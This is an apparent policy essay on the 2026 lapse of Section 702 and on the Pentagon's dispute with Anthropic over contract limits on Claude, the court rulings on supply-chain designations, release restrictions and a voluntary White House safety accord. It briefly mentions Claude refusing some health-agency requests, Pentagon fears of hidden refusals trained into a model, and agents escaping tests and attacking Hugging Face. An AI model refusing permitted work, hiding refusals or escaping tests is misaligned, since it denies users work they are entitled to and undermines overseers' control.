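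Democrats opposed the June extension because Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence, the acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted against the extension, which Locke Step attributes to its lack of a warrant requirement. Section 702 expired on 12 June. Trump later tied its renewal to an elections bill, adding another dispute that had little to do with surveillance.

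The surveillance continued after the lapse, because the court had certified it in March and the law allows collection until a certification expires. In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, a supporter of the programme warned that the lapse would make it harder to track a catastrophic attack. So far the loss seems smaller than that warning suggested. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports testimony from the new director, Jay Clayton, that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected. He still wanted Congress to act soon, because communications companies might refuse to comply.

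The stalemate doesn't suit either side. The certification for the agencies' programme runs out in March 2027, and the advocates still have no warrant requirement. But the stalemate came from a failure to agree, so it isn't evidence that compromise makes surveillance worse.

After the November elections, supporters of the programme tried to renew it before the new Congress met. Senator Mike Rounds suggested attaching it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Reform groups objected that members would then have to choose between the defence bill and a warrant requirement, without a separate vote on warrants. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who favours renewal, told Republicans to accept the deal they could get now, because a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". He may be right about the votes, but waiting until January doesn't change the risk to Americans'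 privacy. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't settled whether the renewal would go into the defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### Which cases fit

| Case | Security and cost | Privacy of innocent people | Worse than both sides' plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailblazer | Failed $1 billion system | Possible safeguards lost | Perhaps, but there was no bargain |
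| Total Information Awareness | Some tools survived | Safeguard research stopped | Possibly, on privacy |
| USA FREEDOM Act | Little intelligence at high cost | Better than bulk collection, worse than none | No |
| Section 702 reforms | Collection continued | Far fewer recorded searches, but no general warrant rule | No |

Only Total Information Awareness comes close to fitting the claim, and too much of its later history is secret to be sure. The USA FREEDOM Act was a poor compromise, but not the worst available. The Section 702 reforms probably left both sides better off than the FBI's old practices did, even if the filtered searches turn out to be a serious problem.

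Four cases are too few to show how often compromise fails, but they suggest that a safeguard is most likely to disappear when it can be separated from the system it limits. Officials could drop ThinThread's protections and DARPA's privacy research while keeping the search tools. An AI law could make that harder by requiring that a system and its safeguards be funded from the same budget and that the system shut down if the safeguards stop working. Outsiders would still need to be able to check the safeguards, since an agency that controls the logs can report that they are working even when they aren't.

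## How the US government used its power over AI firms in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract what the military could do with its AI, and the government punished the company when it refused to relax those limits. The administration also restricted the release of some new models but rejected compulsory licences, and it signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading developers.

### Two limits in a contract

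Much of the public evidence about the dispute comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that quotes the two sides' emails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer systems, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

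Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two bans. It couldn't see what officials asked Claude Gov, its model for national security work, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

In autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to another of its platforms, it told Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

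Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, while both sides argued in public. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but he gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other.

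Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Some civilian agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management, blocked Claude the same day.

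Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract, but they never signed it.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argued that elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier who forbids a lawful operation takes over part of that decision. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. Officials still objected to needing a company's permission. Any ban leaves doubtful cases that somebody has to decide, possibly within minutes. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception. If so, an officer under attack might have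 to wait for an executive's decision.

Officials also doubted that Claude would do what they asked. It had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Pentagon feared that a company with doubts about such uses might train hidden refusals into its next model.

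Neither incident is strong evidence of that. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how Claude was used in the operation. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model before using it, though testers can miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions.

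Anthropic based the two bans on what it knew about its own product. It believed that Claude couldn't yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't cover, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, because a supplier that helps its customer leave can't block an operation for long.

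Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether Claude can run a weapon reliably is a technical question that its developer is well placed to answer. What surveillance the country should allow is a question of values, and voters who dislike Amodei's answer can't replace him as they can members of Congress. But in practice the government's lawyers decide what counts as "lawful", often in secret, and they defended the bulk collection of telephone records for years before an appeals court ruled against it.

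Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause in its own deal with the Pentagon. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't tell how much protection the layer gives without seeing the full contract. OpenAI seems to have relied on technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic wanted a contractual promise. If those safeguards make a model refuse requests, they could restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's bans did, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

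### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from another supplier, and no court questioned its right to do so. Hegseth went further and imposed penalties under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

One law was Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to "any person", adversary or not, who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

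In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under Section 3252. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. But Anthropic told Lin that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had asked about them.

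Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She held that Anthropic wasn't an adversary under Section 3252, because Congress had written that law to address hidden sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

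The reasons for the designation had also changed. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Once the company showed that it had no access to delivered models, the government argued that it might tamper with a future version. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

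Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by giving the company no hearing beforehand. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order stops agencies from carrying out the penalties but leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState quotes his remark that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". He read the 2018 act as applying to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

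| | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Excusable |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

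The two readings of the statutes can both be right, because Congress worded the statutes differently. Congress also put "maliciously" in front of only one of the actions on the 2018 list, which gives Katsas's reading some support. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act required the same malicious intent as Section 3252 and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

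Her view has the advantage of putting some limit on the law. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The Pentagon would still have to show a danger to national security, but judges rarely second-guess such findings.

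The majority's reading creates a particular problem for AI safety because developers align models partly by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and the judges counted that training as manipulation. The judges had a practical concern, since a model that refuses an order in battle could get people killed. But developers that want Pentagon contracts now have a reason to remove refusals, including some that protect the public. OpenAI's safety layer might also count as manipulation if the company had a dispute with the Pentagon.

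The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. The timing partly supports him, because Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause. But Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown, and Hegseth's announcement attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin found that the Pentagon hadn't shown it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused quietly. The refusal and the criticism probably both contributed.

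The majority thought the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. It also held that an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. That may be true, but this reasoning reduces an official's duty to listen when he has firmly made up his mind.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according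 to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Until the case ends, the Pentagon can order a contractor to remove Claude from work for the military, but the contractor may still use Claude elsewhere in its business. Steptoe pointed out that by mid-October the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company announced its Mythos model in April, and within weeks the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started using it. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together. Lin noted that the government never explained why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible answer is that an agency can use a tool to find software flaws without trusting it in combat, but the original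 order had told every agency to stop working with the company.

### Permission to release

Trump's June executive order on AI stated that it did not create mandatory licensing, but the government still restricted releases. It temporarily limited access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and kept export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models until it had negotiated with the company.

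The best argument for using export controls is speed. If a jailbreak lets strangers use a powerful hacking tool, officials can't wait months for Congress to write a licensing law, and export controls let them act at once. A company that sells one online service worldwide may have to withdraw a model completely if it can't tell which users are foreign.

But a developer in this position has most of the disadvantages of licensing and few of its protections. A licensing law would normally specify which tests a model must pass, how long the agency has to decide, and where the developer can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate instead, which raises the worry about bargaining over technical questions. Outsiders can't tell whether the controls ended because Anthropic fixed the fault, because it offered something in return, or because officials decided that the fault didn't matter.

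California and New York have written their own AI rules, but a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeds before Congress passes a national law, even more will depend on what federal officials privately ask of AI firms.

### An accord and a task force

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech report, lists the accord's four commitments. Each company would set up internal controls to track what its models can do, create a team to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee the team. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it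 morally binding.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

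The force has two aims that may conflict. Trump said its job was to keep America ahead in superintelligence, but it is also asking companies to admit when their models misbehave. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Clayton's other job adds another difficulty because intelligence agencies buy these models and would benefit from getting them early. But the job also gives him access to evidence of foreign theft and misuse that a civilian regulator might never see.

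Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
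| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are more specific than the September text, and it will be clear when a company misses a date. But each company can apparently write its own minimum standards. Auditors can check whether a company follows its standards, but a company with low ones may pass more easily than a stricter rival. The standards also come a month after the auditors. This order is odd, but it could help if the auditors use that month to say what the standards should contain.

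At the same meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may well be correct, but a joint statement by the government and the developers isn't much evidence on a technical question, and independent cryptographers should be able to check the claim.

### What the November elections changed

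The Democrats' victory in both houses didn't change any of the year's measures, because the president or his officials had taken all of them without a new law. Trump can also veto a bill to reverse them.

The elections make it more likely that Congress will ask questions. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to explain to congressional committees which milder measures it considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters about Anthropic without that explanation, and Lin noted that Congress hadn't asked for more information. A committee under Democratic control could demand the explanation, along with the evidence behind the export controls. It could also call the new auditors to testify, though companies might then be more careful about what they show the auditors.

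Congress could also settle the dispute over "manipulate" by adding one sentence to the 2018 act that excludes openly stated contract terms and documented safety training. The Pentagon could still drop any supplier whose product didn't suit it, but it couldn't use this law to ban that supplier from other companies' military work.

### The worst of both, or room to learn

At the end of 2026, American officials held wide powers over AI companies that no statute had been written to grant, while the companies enforced their own safety rules. A critic could fairly call this worse than either licensing or private control under general law, because it does not reliably give the public mandatory tests for models, as licensing would, or give developers the freedom to refuse the government, as private control would.

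The practice of 2026 also rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose one developer has weak security but accepts every clause the Pentagon wants, and another hires strict auditors and publishes its faults but refuses one use of its model. The second has more reason to fear the government, while the first can miss every deadline in the accord without breaking a law.

Some people in the industry say that fear has already changed how they behave. In Lin's court, associations of government contractors described cancelled contracts, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage open debate about risks. Both groups had an interest in the case. Anthropic itself kept speaking publicly, with Amodei publishing proposals for stricter regulation throughout the autumn, and the government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. But Lin's injunction had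 protected Anthropic from the broadest penalties since March. A smaller developer might be unable to pay for two lawsuits, and might accept the clause without anyone hearing about it.

The best defence of the administration's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good permanent rules. A law passed in June 2026 would probably not have covered groups of agents escaping their tests in much detail, because OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July. By December the companies had agreed to announce checks for models that enter other systems unexpectedly. Legislation would almost certainly have taken longer, and outdated tests are harder to remove from a statute than from voluntary terms, which can change at the next meeting.

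The argument for waiting is reasonable, but waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The published milestones don't require auditors to report to the public or use comparable tests. If each company keeps its results to itself, Congress may know little more in 2028 than it does now. Developers that want to delay regulation would then have little reason to publish much.

Uncertainty about AI is a reason not to fix the companies' duties too early, but it does not justify letting officials act without written limits. Even without knowing how dangerous the next model will be, the administration could keep the accord voluntary and still publish its reasons for restricting a model, give each restriction an end date and let the developer appeal. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker.

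The year's events don't quite amount to a worst-of-both-worlds compromise, because the two sides never struck one overall bargain. The government imposed the designation, and it rejected licensing without getting anything in exchange. The accord was a bargain, but its most likely fault is that it will do too little. It could still help if the auditors are independent and the companies publish the auditors' findings.

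In the Pentagon dispute, the failure to make a deal did more damage than a deal would have. Either side's plan would have kept Claude available for most military work, with or without the two bans, and ending the contract in the ordinary way would have let them part without penalties. Instead, the Pentagon set out to remove a product it had praised, Anthropic faced losing much of its government business, and the two sides were still in court nine months later. There is still no law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons that would bind the next supplier.
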